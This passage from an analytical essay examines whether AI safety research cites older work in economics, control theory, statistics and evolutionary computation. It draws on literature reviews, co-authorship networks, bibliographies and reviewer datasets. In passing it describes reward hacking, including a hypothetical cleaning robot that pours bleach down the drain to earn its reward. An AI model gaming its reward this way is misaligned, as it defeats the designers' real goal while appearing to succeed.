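- the effects of AI on people and society, with terms such as trust and accountability
- safe reinforcement learning, where a system must respect constraints while it learns
- supervised learning, mainly the accuracy and robustness of classifiers
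- adversarial attacks, where someone alters an input to make a model fail

The papers in the second cluster deal with stability, convergence, optimal control and constraint satisfaction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that this emphasis "directly mirrors the principles of control theory and systems engineering". They compare the third cluster with reliability engineering and the fourth with cybersecurity, and conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of traditional technological safety.

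This conclusion is reasonable as a statement about subject matter. It doesn't answer the critics, who agree that the problems are similar but say that AI safety researchers ignore the older solutions. The abstract of a paper about keeping a robot within its constraints would contain the same terms whether or not the paper cited older work in control theory. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't check the bibliographies for older research, so their finding is consistent with researchers either using it or ignoring it.

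The review's selection of papers probably also made the two fields look closer. Scopus and Web of Science index many engineering journals. A control engineer's paper on training a learning system to steer a nonlinear machine would qualify for the review if the engineer gave safety as a reason, and that engineer would already know control theory. The most common risk in the review was "noise and outliers", and its supervised-learning cluster includes papers on support vector machines and random forests. Many statisticians would regard such papers as ordinary work on robust estimation.

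The critics are mostly describing other authors, who publish preprints and forum posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out forums such as LessWrong and includes arXiv preprints only when the citation search led to them. Most of the 383 papers may therefore build on older engineering even if the papers the critics criticize do not.

Shared terms can mislead in other ways too. "AI control" is a recent research area on how to constrain AI systems that may behave harmfully. It shares a word with control theory, but a paper on it need not use any feedback or stability analysis. "Goodhart's law", which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Many AI safety authors now use the phrase as a technical term of their own, and it can appear in a paper that cites no economist. It is just as easy to miss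 a real connection, because an author may base a proof on contract theory and never mention contracts in the abstract.

#### A larger corpus with the same limit

To compare AI safety with AI ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, extended the collection to 3,550 papers, 1,780 on safety and 1,770 on ethics. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so the safety papers combine the 383 papers from the first review with 1,397 from a list of 35 organizations and some individual researchers. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and several nonprofit groups, which brings in many of the preprints the first review missed.

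The study found that ethics papers concentrate on injustice and existing harms, while safety papers concentrate on anticipating the risks of new AI capabilities. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appear in both. The study also describes a danger similar to what the critics allege. When two communities share venues but work separately, the concepts of one may be "rediscovered" by the other "without cross-citation or learning".

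This is a warning about what could happen. The study couldn't measure how often it does, because its text analysis used only titles and abstracts, which normally contain no references. The warning also concerns two young communities that work side by side. Failing to cite ethics papers from 2020 might have different causes from failing to cite economics from 1991. An author may avoid citing a rival community on purpose, but one who doesn't cite an old economics result has more likely never heard of it.

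Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also tracked how similar the two groups' abstracts were to each other each year. A rise in similarity could mean that researchers had begun to read the other group's work. It could equally mean that both groups had begun to write about the same language models, which is hard to rule out for the years after 2022.

The corpus would still be useful for a study of references, since its annotated list of papers is public. Anyone who used it to measure a trend would have to allow for its two sources. The original search ended in November 2023, and later safety papers come from the lists of organizations and researchers. If papers from AI companies cite differently from papers in engineering journals, the average would change in 2024 just because the collection method did.

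*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, nearly twenty times as many as the 2026 comparison of safety and ethics. It measures the share of papers that focus on safety, ethics or race, and whether authors describe harm to people in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. The larger sample adds no information about references, because it contains only abstracts.

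### Co-authorship

Collaboration is better evidence of contact between fields than shared terms are, because someone who writes a paper with a control theorist will probably learn some control theory. In the largest study of such collaboration, Roytburg and Miller asked how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together.

The study started with 102,329 papers from the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. It classified the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. It classified authors in the same way, by the papers they had written.

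Their headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations take place within one of the two communities. For safety researchers alone the figure is 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both. The explanation is that a collaboration across the divide counts against each community separately, but only once in the total. Let $a$ be the number of links between two safety researchers, $b$ the number between two ethics researchers, and $c$ the number that cross the divide. Then

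$$\frac{a}{a+c} = 0.735, \qquad \frac{b}{b+c} = 0.682 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{a+b}{a+b+c} = 0.831$$

The three published figures fit together exactly, but the equations do not account for researchers who had published on both safety and ethics. These researchers made up 51% of the authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped their collaborations from the calculation or assigned each researcher to one side. If they dropped the collaborations, the 83.1% describes only researchers who had published on just one side, who are the least likely to collaborate with the other.

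The division between safety and ethics authors is still real. The network contained 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, so if they had chosen partners at random, about 51% of their collaborations would have been within one community. The actual share was higher, and the published tests against shuffled networks show that the excess is very unlikely to be chance. The papers are less divided than the authors. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that had an author in common, only 46.5% of the links from safety papers went to other safety papers.

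Another prominent result, the concentration of connections between the two communities, is weaker than it looks because nearly all of it comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone else. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of these connections. The detailed results give a similar figure for authors, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest paths from safety to ethics. When the researchers shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure for authors was still 86.4%.

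Roytburg and Miller published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026 with the same headline numbers. It is good evidence of a social distance between AI safety and AI ethics. It doesn't include economists, control theorists or evolutionary computation researchers as separate groups, so it doesn't measure AI safety's distance from any of them.

Co-authorship is a poor measure of attention to older work. An author can cite a paper from 1956 but usually can't write a new one with the person who wrote it. A team of only AI safety researchers can read and use the older literature with care, while a control theorist may join a safety paper to run an experiment and add no references. The co-authorship network also includes only authors with at least two papers in the collection, who are 22% of the total. It would leave out an economist who wrote a single AI safety paper, even if that paper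 contained the references that critics want.

#### Why researchers have avoided citation analysis

Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship rather than citations because, they argue, citation data are noisy and an imperfect sign that one author has absorbed another's ideas. They add that citations run in only one direction, which makes it harder to measure how separate two groups are. They concede that co-authorship misses the "passive influence captured by citation networks", so their result doesn't prove a lack of intellectual exchange.

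Their objection about noise is fair, since many references are passing mentions. Their objection about direction doesn't apply here, because the question is only whether newer papers cite older ones.

A group of doctoral students in social science faced the same choice in a smaller study. They compiled 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark works and checking their list against reading lists from the field. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95% of the authors are in a single connected network. Fewer than 10% of the authors are affiliated with more than one institution across the papers, but they make up over 60% of the quarter of authors who do most to connect the others.

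The students considered adding citation analysis but decided against it for three reasons. They couldn't find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age, especially in a field of posts and preprints. Citations are also more ambiguous than shared authorship. Finally, the students were more interested in who works with whom than in influence.

Only their concern about ambiguity would apply to a study of references. Researchers who count citations received have to correct for a paper's age, because a 2016 paper has had ten years to collect them, but measuring the age of references doesn't require this correction. Resolving the ambiguity is harder, because someone would have to read a sample of the papers to tell engagement from bare mentions.

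The choice of papers would matter more than either problem. The students tried to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and readers said the list was narrow. One estimated that adding the publication lists of training programs and research groups would bring it to 400 or 500 papers. Landmark papers might cite more older work than average because they often have to define a problem from scratch, or less because nobody had yet pointed out the connections. Counting references in the canon alone wouldn't show which is true, or how much older work other papers cite.

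### Most of the papers are very recent

A 2026 classification covers much more of the peer-reviewed literature. It used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025). The model labeled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety, under a definition that excludes most work on fairness and truthfulness.

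| Year | AI safety's share of accepted papers | Number of AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 |

About 91% of these papers appeared in 2024 or later, so an average over the whole period would mostly describe the last three years. Yearly figures would avoid this, but the early ones would rest on very few papers. If one of the nine papers from 2019 had an unusually long list of economics references, interest in economics could seem to have declined since then. Combining 2019 to 2022 would give a more reasonable baseline of 114 papers.

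The mix of topics also changed. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Across all years, there are 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on training for alignment and 298 on adversarial robustness. These topics have different older literatures, and some are much closer to a neighboring field than others. A change in references between 2020 and 2026 might therefore reflect only the change in topics, unless papers are compared within each topic.

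The mix of researchers writing safety papers also changed. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a safety organization or funder on a prepared list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one. The list is incomplete, so both figures are minimums, but most of the growth evidently came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. Some of them may have brought references from their old fields, so a rise in such references could reflect a change in who writes safety papers rather than a change in researchers' citation habits.

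The classification covers only main-conference papers, so it omits workshop papers, preprints and forum posts, where the critics say the neglect is worst. Its creators suggest studying citation networks in future work, including whether papers from safety organizations cite papers by independent researchers. That analysis would trace citations within AI safety. To count citations of older economics or control theory, someone would also have to identify the field and publication year of cited works outside the collection.

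## What individual AI safety papers cite and leave out

Several specialists in older fields have checked AI safety papers for citations to earlier research and published what they found missing. They looked mostly for work from their own fields, though, and none of those discussed below read a representative sample of papers.

### Four gaps that a specialist in formal methods found

The most detailed complaint is *Alignment Gaps*, a post on LessWrong whose author works for the telecommunications company Ericsson. The post refers to a March 2024 course on AI alignment, so it dates from that year or later. Its author pairs four topics in AI safety with academic research that could inform them:

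- mechanistic interpretability, with formal verification, which translates a model into logical formulas and then proves properties of it
- AI safety via debate, with argumentative dialogue games, in which software agents exchange claims under fixed rules
- value alignment, the attempt to match an AI system's preferences to human ones, with computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision
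- cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together for human benefit, with research on algorithmic fairness

The clearest case is *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 preprint in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue over a question while a human judges which gave the better information. According to the post, the preprint doesn't mention about two decades of research on dialogue games. The rules of these games determine which agent may speak, whether it may assert, challenge, inquire or concede, and how it may respond to earlier claims. They also determine the outcome, such as the set of claims that every agent accepts at the end. Researchers had already studied which strategies lead to sound inferences or to the acceptance of true claims, and the post links to papers from 1997 to 2005.

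The post's best evidence is that other researchers have since formalized AI debate with tools from argumentation theory, once in a framework inspired by argumentation protocols and once for moral debates. The older field therefore had the terms to describe the newer idea. It is less clear that the older work would have changed the preprint's method or conclusion, because the proposal depends on whether human judges will pick the honest debater, and a formal protocol doesn't establish that.

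The complaint about value alignment is different because the preprint it criticizes does cite the older field. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* uses some ideas from social choice theory, but the post's author objects that it then dismisses the field as inadequate and doesn't engage with established work on reasoning about preferences. A researcher who only counted references would classify this preprint as a success.

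The post also praises one preprint, an agenda of open problems in cooperative AI. The preprint reviews game theory and research on systems of many agents, including negotiation and automated argumentation. It then argues that this older work isn't enough because open systems with many different agents need agents that learn. The post still recommends adding fairness research, but only to broaden a review it considers good already.

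The post claims that alignment preprints "often" fail to cite relevant academic work, but it names only two that fall short and one that does well. It doesn't list the other preprints its author read. The author calls the post an "informed guess" based on quick scouting, and admits a bias toward formal methods, especially argumentation. The post identifies specific works that safety researchers could read, but its evidence can't show how often preprints fail to cite such work.

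The post also says little about economics, control theory, statistics or evolutionary computation. Of the four literatures treated as older, only social choice overlaps with economics, and algorithmic fairness is actually a recent field. Formal verification is older, but the tools that the post recommends for verifying neural networks are recent. The post relies on a private communication to address whether such tools could handle large models. According to that communication, they can verify some properties of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds, but leading language models are far larger.

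*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) makes the same complaint more briefly. It lists formal verification, social choice theory and philosophy of science as older fields that alignment research doesn't yet fully draw on. The list has three references, from 2009, 2019 and 2022, so only one predates 2015.

### Whether a relevant work has to be cited

One reader of *Alignment Gaps* was glad to learn about argumentation games but didn't agree that every omission was a failing. The reader compared some of the complaints to asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite a paper on mice. Psychologists should know that research on mice exists, but not every paper needs a paragraph about it. Similarly, a paper on interpreting deep neural networks can leave out work on interpreting decision trees.

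The reader thought preferences were a harder case because work on them is more like engineering than science. Engineers should compare a new solution with earlier attempts if that helps their audience. But the reader expected that few papers on learning human values would benefit from a comparison with prospect theory, a well-known model in economics of how people make risky choices.

The post's author replied that nobody has to cite everything relevant. Authors should search briefly for closely related work, and if they find some, they can do one of three things:

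- mention it, so that readers can follow it up
- mention it and argue that it doesn't apply
- use it, or show a concrete problem that it fails to solve

The author's example of a justified dismissal was a leading mechanistic interpretability paper that discusses standard methods of explaining models and rejects them as unsuitable.

The two positions are closer than they look, because the reader wants citations that help the audience and the author would accept a single sentence explaining why an older approach doesn't apply. They still disagree about formal verification. The author thinks that anyone studying what happens inside a network must know about attempts to prove properties of networks and should explain how their own work relates to them. The reader would expect such citations once researchers start translating parts of networks into formal languages, which the post recommends but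 few have tried.

The author suggests searching for similar keywords, but also says that the overlooked articles don't use the typical terms of alignment research. A search for "debate" might lead to work on dialogue games, but a search for "reward hacking" (scoring well in a way nobody intended) is unlikely to lead to a 1975 management article about employee incentives. Researchers who followed the advice would still miss much of the work that critics have in mind.

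Other replies suggest that some of the omissions happened because people didn't know about the older work. A second reader found papers in the post that were new to them. A third planned a similar comparison between interpretability and several fields, including genetic programming, a method of evolving computer programs. None of the readers said they had knowingly left out older work, though people who had done so may have been less likely to reply.

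### Control theory that is "often implicit or absent"

Perrier (2025), an advocate of control theory, argues in *Out of Control* that optimal control should be central to AI alignment. In optimal control, an engineer writes equations for how a system changes, assigns a penalty to each outcome, and calculates which actions minimize the total penalty. Perrier writes that the direct application of this theory is "often implicit or absent" in alignment research.

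His evidence is a classification of the field. He sorts alignment research into six groups:

- learning from human preferences
- training on written principles
- theories of how a system can learn values
- safety tests and protocols
- work on unexpected behavior and hidden properties of models
- conceptual work together with mechanistic interpretability

Perrier cites about thirty works to illustrate the groups, but he doesn't count citations or report whether those works cite control theory. He also doesn't identify a paper whose conclusion would have changed if it had used a particular control result. His claim therefore rests on his judgment as someone who knows both literatures.

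Perrier qualifies the claim, writing that alignment research doesn't take place in a "control theory vacuum" and that researchers have successfully applied game theory, for example. He thinks the most neglected tool is stochastic optimal control, the branch of control theory that deals with noise and uncertainty.

To show what this tool could add, Perrier works through a simplified model of training:

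$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of the model's $n$ parameters at step $t$, $u_t$ is the update that training applies, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. The score $y_t$ measures one aspect of behavior, such as toxicity, as a known weighted sum of the parameters. Perrier applies a standard solution in which a Kalman filter estimates the hidden parameters from the noisy score, and a controller then calculates the best update from that estimate. He concludes that this combination has the lowest possible expected cost, even though only the score is observed.

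The example doesn't work for a model with many noisy parameters. Each score reveals only one weighted sum of them. Nothing in the equations transfers information from other combinations of parameters into that sum, so noise builds up in those combinations without the filter ever detecting it. The algebra confirms this. With Perrier's values, his equation for the filter's long-run uncertainty $P$ reduces to

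$$\Sigma_\xi = \frac{P c\, c^\top P}{c^\top P c + \sigma_v^2}$$

where $\Sigma_\xi$ describes the noise in the parameters and $\sigma_v^2$ is the noise in the score. The right-hand side is a matrix of rank one, which means that it can describe noise in only one direction. If the noise moves the parameters in two or more independent directions, the equation has no solution and the filter never settles.

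Under the assumptions of Perrier's example, a single safety score isn't enough to determine the state of a whole model. Control engineers call this problem a lack of observability and routinely check for it. The example therefore shows a use for control theory, though not the one Perrier intended, and it doesn't provide a method that alignment researchers have missed.

Perrier also answers the objection that language models are too large and too nonlinear for control theory. He replies that stochastic and robust control exist to handle uncertainty, that approximate models can still give useful safety bounds, and that practical controllers often use approximate solutions over short horizons. These are reasonable grounds for trying the methods, but his examples of success come from areas such as swarm robotics, not from language models. An alignment researcher who leaves out optimal control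 might not know about it or might doubt that it applies. Readers can't tell which from the paper unless it explains the omission, as *Alignment Gaps* advises.

### Older work in four bibliographies

Bibliographies offer a partial check on such claims. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda, draws on all four neighboring fields. Three other papers connect badly specified objectives with the *principal–agent problem* from economics, in which one party has to motivate another to act on its behalf: *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

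The selection of papers favors AI safety, because the agenda is well known and unusually broad, and a paper that mentions the principal–agent problem is likely to cite some economics. Economics is also the only field with a recent paper to compare with the early ones. The table gives examples of older work from each field and illustrates how papers treat it, but it can't be used to estimate a trend.

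| Field | AI safety paper | Older work or idea cited | What the paper does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Kerr (1975), Jensen and Meckling (1976), Gibbons (1998) | Explains how the AI case differs |
| Economics | Amodei and colleagues | Goodhart's law | Uses it to explain one cause of reward hacking |
| Economics | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Kerr (1975), Williamson (1975), Klein and colleagues (1978), Shavell (1980) | Mentions them as background; the proofs don't use them |
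| Economics | *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* | Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), Laffont and Martimort (2001) | Summarizes their lesson under related work |
| Statistics | Amodei and colleagues | Correction for covariate shift | Gives the method and its main weakness |
| Statistics | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Bradley and Terry (1952) | Mentions it as background, under economics |
| Control theory | Amodei and colleagues | H-infinity control | Mentions it in one sentence |
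| Evolutionary computation | Amodei and colleagues | Unexpected solutions from genetic algorithms | Uses them as evidence that reward hacking is widespread |

#### Economics in papers on badly specified objectives

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is a good example of how to cite an older field briefly. It models a human and a robot that share a goal, which only the human knows and the robot has to learn. Its section on principal–agent models begins with Kerr's 1975 article on misaligned incentives, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". The section then cites Jensen and Meckling when describing the employer's problem, and refers readers to a 1998 survey by Gibbons.

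The same section explains that the economic models don't carry over directly because human agents have interests of their own, a reason Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later repeated. In AI, according to the paper, misalignment arises only because the designer knows something about the goal that the system doesn't. If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. This is the second option in the LessWrong reply, citing the older work and arguing that it doesn't apply.

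The argument depends on the assumption that a system adopts the goal its designers specify. Later research on *goal misgeneralization* challenged this assumption by describing systems that learned a different goal even though their reward was correct. If a trained system can acquire its own goals, economic models of agents with their own interests may be more relevant than they seemed in 2016. Because the paper explains why it set economics aside, later readers can check whether that reason still holds.

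Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite more economics but use it less directly. They ask what happens when an AI system optimizes an objective that leaves out some of the things its designer cares about. In their example, a content platform's goals are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

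Suppose all four attributes start at 5, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality would raise those two to about 7.1 each and let the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result. If moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attributes can fall low enough, then optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the designer's utility below any given level.

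The paper has 36 references, of which 15 date from before 2015. Ten of those 15 come from AI research, including Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, both early works on AI risk. The other five date from 1952 to 1980 and come from economics, management, law and statistics. They raise the paper's mean reference age from 6.3 to 12.2 years. Nguyen and Eger found a mean of 7.6 years for machine learning papers in 2022. If management and law count as part of economics, five of the 36 references (14%) are both at least ten years old and from a neighboring field.

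This paper uses all five works only as background, and none appears in its model or proofs, though it would score highly on either measure of attention to older research. The introduction cites Kerr for the remark that small changes to incentives can have surprising effects. A single sentence in the related-work section cites three of the others, each for one reason why contracts are incomplete: Williamson for unintended errors, Klein and colleagues for difficulties of enforcement, and Shavell for the cost of thinking through and drafting a contract.

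The model does rest on an idea from economics, but the paper takes it from a newer source. To justify assuming that an objective will always be incomplete, the paper cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, whose work on incomplete contracts gives reasons why nobody can specify everything. A count of references from before 2015 would miss this link and include the five older references that the argument doesn't use.

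Some older ideas appear in the paper with no reference at all. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why too much optimization does harm, they use decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost, both textbook ideas in economics. They combine the two in a ratio that they call *sensitivity*:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

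One paper uses a fraction whose top is how much utility $U$ rises with a little more of attribute $s_i$, and whose bottom is how much of the limited resources $C$ that increase takes. One of the paper's proofs also uses the Tietze extension theorem without citing a source for it. Researchers don't usually cite textbook knowledge, so these omissions aren't failings, but they mean a paper can rely on older work that isn't in its bibliography.

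The paper's proposed solution is to let the human revise the objective at regular intervals. At each step, the human rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and stops or changes the objective before the system has moved too far. If the system moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources, each step improves the outcome until the most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had listed planned renegotiation among the reasons why contracts are incomplete. Parties leave gaps because they expect to fill them when they know more. They cited economics papers on this from 2010 and 2013, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite neither. A reviewer from economics could judge whether those papers would have improved the theorem.

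The 2021 paper's bibliography also lacks *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom's well-known 1991 paper on employees who neglect whatever their bonus doesn't measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the 2026 preprint, does cite it, together with a 2001 work by Laffont and Martimort. A short passage under related work describes the principal–agent problem and concludes that optimizing measurable proxies can lead agents away from what the principal really wants. These papers don't show steady improvement, though, because the 2021 paper includes older economics that this passage doesn't mention, and the 2016 paper had already explained how the economic models differ from the AI case.

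These papers also aren't independent of one another. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the 2016 and 2021 papers as well as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which the 2026 preprint cites for the connection between reward functions and the principal–agent problem. Much of the economics in these bibliographies may therefore come from the interests of one researcher and his readers. An analyst who found more economics references across the field would want to know how many authors were responsible for them.

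The 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, on ranking items by comparing them in pairs, appeared in *Biometrika*, a statistics journal, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite it to support the claim that learning people's preferences is "an old problem in economics". A program that sorted references by journal would count it under statistics, while one that relied on the citing sentence would count it under economics. The choice would change the separate shares for the two fields but not the total for neighboring fields.

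#### An early agenda that draws on all four fields

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, describes five problems: side effects, reward hacking, oversight that takes too much time or money to provide often, dangerous exploration, and changes between training and use. With more than 160 references, the paper hardly ignores earlier research in general, but how much it says about older work depends on the problem.

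"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" engages most closely with statistics. For the problem of conditions that change after training, it describes the covariate shift assumption and the standard correction, which reweights the training examples. It also explains that the correction fails when the old and new conditions are not similar, because the weights then vary enormously.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 1,000 patients, of whom ten are elderly, and then uses it where half the patients are elderly. To raise the elderly share from 1% to 50%, each elderly patient in the training data must count 50 times. Half of the corrected estimate then depends on ten people, and one unusual case among them could distort it badly. By stating this weakness, Amodei and colleagues tell readers both what the older method can do and why it doesn't solve the safety problem, which meets the most demanding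 of the three options in the LessWrong reply.

Amodei and colleagues cite two references from evolutionary computation for the observation that genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions by selection, often produce unexpected but formally correct results. In their example, a circuit meant to keep time instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. They combine such cases with examples from other areas, including online ad placement, and infer that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem. The two references also show that some published work on this behavior was already available in 2016.

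"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses economics unevenly. It credits "the economics literature" with Goodhart's law and applies the law to a cleaning robot. If the robot's designers notice that offices get cleaner as it uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach, it may simply pour the bleach down the drain. The paper also describes some feedback loops as a special case of the law. When it discusses side effects, it describes the real aim as avoiding "negative externalities", the economists' term for costs that fall on other people, but gives no economics reference there.

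"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains why it covers some literatures more fully than others. It reviews prior work at length for exploration and changing conditions, and says that less exists on reward hacking and side effects. An economist could dispute that, since Kerr had written about badly chosen rewards 41 years earlier. But the paper is about machine learning systems, and Amodei and colleagues may have meant that few people had studied the problem in such systems. Critics who accuse safety researchers of ignoring older work and researchers who say little prior work exists may simply define "prior work" differently.

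Control theory gets the least attention of the four fields. Amodei and colleagues suggest letting a system explore freely wherever even the worst action would do limited or reversible harm. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try risky maneuvers because there is time to rescue it. They say this idea "seems related to H-infinity control", a method for designing controllers that limit the effect of the worst possible disturbance. They don't explain the connection, and a safety researcher who had never studied control theory couldn't tell from that sentence whether the method would help. Nine years later, Perrier urged alignment researchers to adopt a toolkit that included H-infinity control.

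Amodei and colleagues may have expected readers to use more of the older work than their brief mention suggests. They call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems, and refer readers to two existing reviews instead of covering the literature. In those reviews, readers could find older methods that the paper never cites directly.

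## What reviewers say about missing prior work

Specialists who criticize AI safety papers usually do so after publication. Peer reviewers read a paper before publication and can name a specific work that the authors should add. NeurIPS publishes reviews of the papers it accepts and of some that it rejects, while ICLR routinely publishes reviews of rejected papers as well. These reviews contain thousands of judgments about missing prior work, though most concern machine learning papers unrelated to safety.

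### Missed citations at NeurIPS and ICLR

Long, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered the largest collection, described in *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers*, to train software to find works that authors had overlooked. It contains 34,613 reviews of papers that NeurIPS accepted between 2013 and 2021, and 41,530 reviews of submissions to ICLR between 2017 and 2022.

Reviewers tend to use a short form, such as a name and a year, when they discuss a work the paper already cites. When they want a work added, they tend to give a full reference at the end of the review, or a link. Long and colleagues therefore treated full references and links as missed citations. They extracted these with a program, looked up the references in two databases of research papers, discarded links that didn't lead to research papers, and checked unmatched titles by hand.

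| | ICLR | NeurIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews collected | 41,530 | 34,613 | 76,143 |
| Reviews that name a missed work | 5,872 (14%) | 3,228 (9%) | 9,100 (12%) |
| Papers collected | 12,072 | 9,526 | 21,598 |
| Papers with at least one missed work | 5,127 (42%) | 2,401 (25%) | 7,528 (35%) |

Reviewers of the same paper seldom both named a missed work. The 9,100 reviews that named one covered 7,528 papers, so at least 79% of those papers had only one such review. At ICLR, the overlap was no greater than chance would produce. Papers there had 3.4 reviews on average. If every review had the same 14% chance of naming a missed work, about 41% of papers would have received at least one such review, and the actual share was 42%. At NeurIPS, the same calculation gives 30%, but the actual share was 25%, so reviewers there overlapped somewhat more than chance would produce.

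The ICLR result would make sense if nearly every paper omits something that some reviewer would ask for, and whether anyone mentions it depends on who reviews the paper. The extraction method may also undercount agreement among reviewers, because it misses requests they make in ordinary prose.

#### Reviewers mostly ask for recent work

More than 60% of the works that reviewers said were missing had appeared in the three years before the submission, compared with at most 40% of the works the submissions cited. Reviewers recommended papers from NeurIPS and ICLR more often than from any other venue.

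These figures give a rough idea of how often reviewers ask for much older work. Suppose again that the number of works falls by the same percentage with each year of age. If at most 40% of missed works were four or more years old, the share that was at least ten years old would be at most

$$0.4^{10/4} \approx 10\%$$

At least 60% of the papers' own references were four or more years old, and the same calculation estimates that at least 28% were ten or more years old. The dataset contains about 19,100 reviewer requests, so on this estimate reviewers asked for work at least ten years old no more than about 1,900 times, in nearly 21,600 papers and across all fields. The true number could be higher if the distribution of ages has a longer tail than the calculation assumes.

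Adding every work that reviewers requested would probably have made papers' bibliographies newer on average, so ordinary machine learning review doesn't seem to do much to correct the neglect of older research. Reviewers could request mostly recent work for at least two innocent reasons. They have to judge whether a paper is new, and a competing paper from last year threatens its novelty more directly than a classic does. Authors may also have cited the relevant classics already, which would leave mostly recent works to request. But reviewers who didn't know the older literature would also request mostly recent work.

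#### Biases in the dataset

The count misses a reviewer who, for example, tells authors to read the economics of contracts but gives no reference or link. Reading reviews by hand seems to find more. Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) read 60 reviews of rejected NeurIPS papers for *CLAIMCHECK*, a dataset of reviewer criticisms, and found 56 related works that the reviewers had cited, or nearly one per review, while Long and colleagues found one for every four reviews. The comparison is loose because Ou and colleagues had selected reviews that dispute a paper's claims, and some of the 56 works may already have been in the papers' bibliographies.

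The NeurIPS part contains only accepted papers, so it leaves out any that the conference rejected for overlooking earlier work. This may be one reason its rate is lower than ICLR's, though the two conferences also had different reviewers and the data cover different years for each. Pooling them to measure a trend would produce a misleading jump in 2017, when rejected ICLR papers enter the data and change the mix of papers.

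Software can't yet replace a reviewer who knows the older field. The best system that Long and colleagues tested placed about 26% of the missed works among its first ten suggestions, and 19% when the pool included 40,810 more papers. These systems compare titles and abstracts, so they may overlook a work that shares no vocabulary with the submission. This problem is likely to be worst for older work from neighboring fields.

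### Related work among the weaknesses that reviewers list

Other researchers have sorted reviewers' criticisms by type, which can include complaints that lack a full reference. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to label the weaknesses in reviews of 4,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Its labels agreed with human ones 84% of the time.

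One of their categories, "References & Related Work", contains three specific complaints: missing related work, missing important prior work and outdated references. A paper can therefore receive a label for citing works that are too old, but no separate label exists for neglecting older research. A request for an economics paper from 1991 would count the same as a request for last month's preprint.

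Kargaran and colleagues don't state in their text how often reviewers complained about missing prior work. Their chart of common weaknesses includes only categories with more than one mention per review, which is a high threshold for complaints about citations. In the dataset of missed citations, only 12% of reviews named any missed work. The 4,000 papers also wouldn't give a reliable rate for ICLR as a whole, because the sample represents different outcomes of the authors' replies equally, though some outcomes were much more common than others.

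The study estimates which weaknesses best predict a reviewer's score. Problems with novelty were the strongest predictor, followed by problems with experiments, methodology and motivation. Related work wasn't among the leading predictors. Complaints about it may have been rare, or reviewers may have treated a missing reference as easy to fix.

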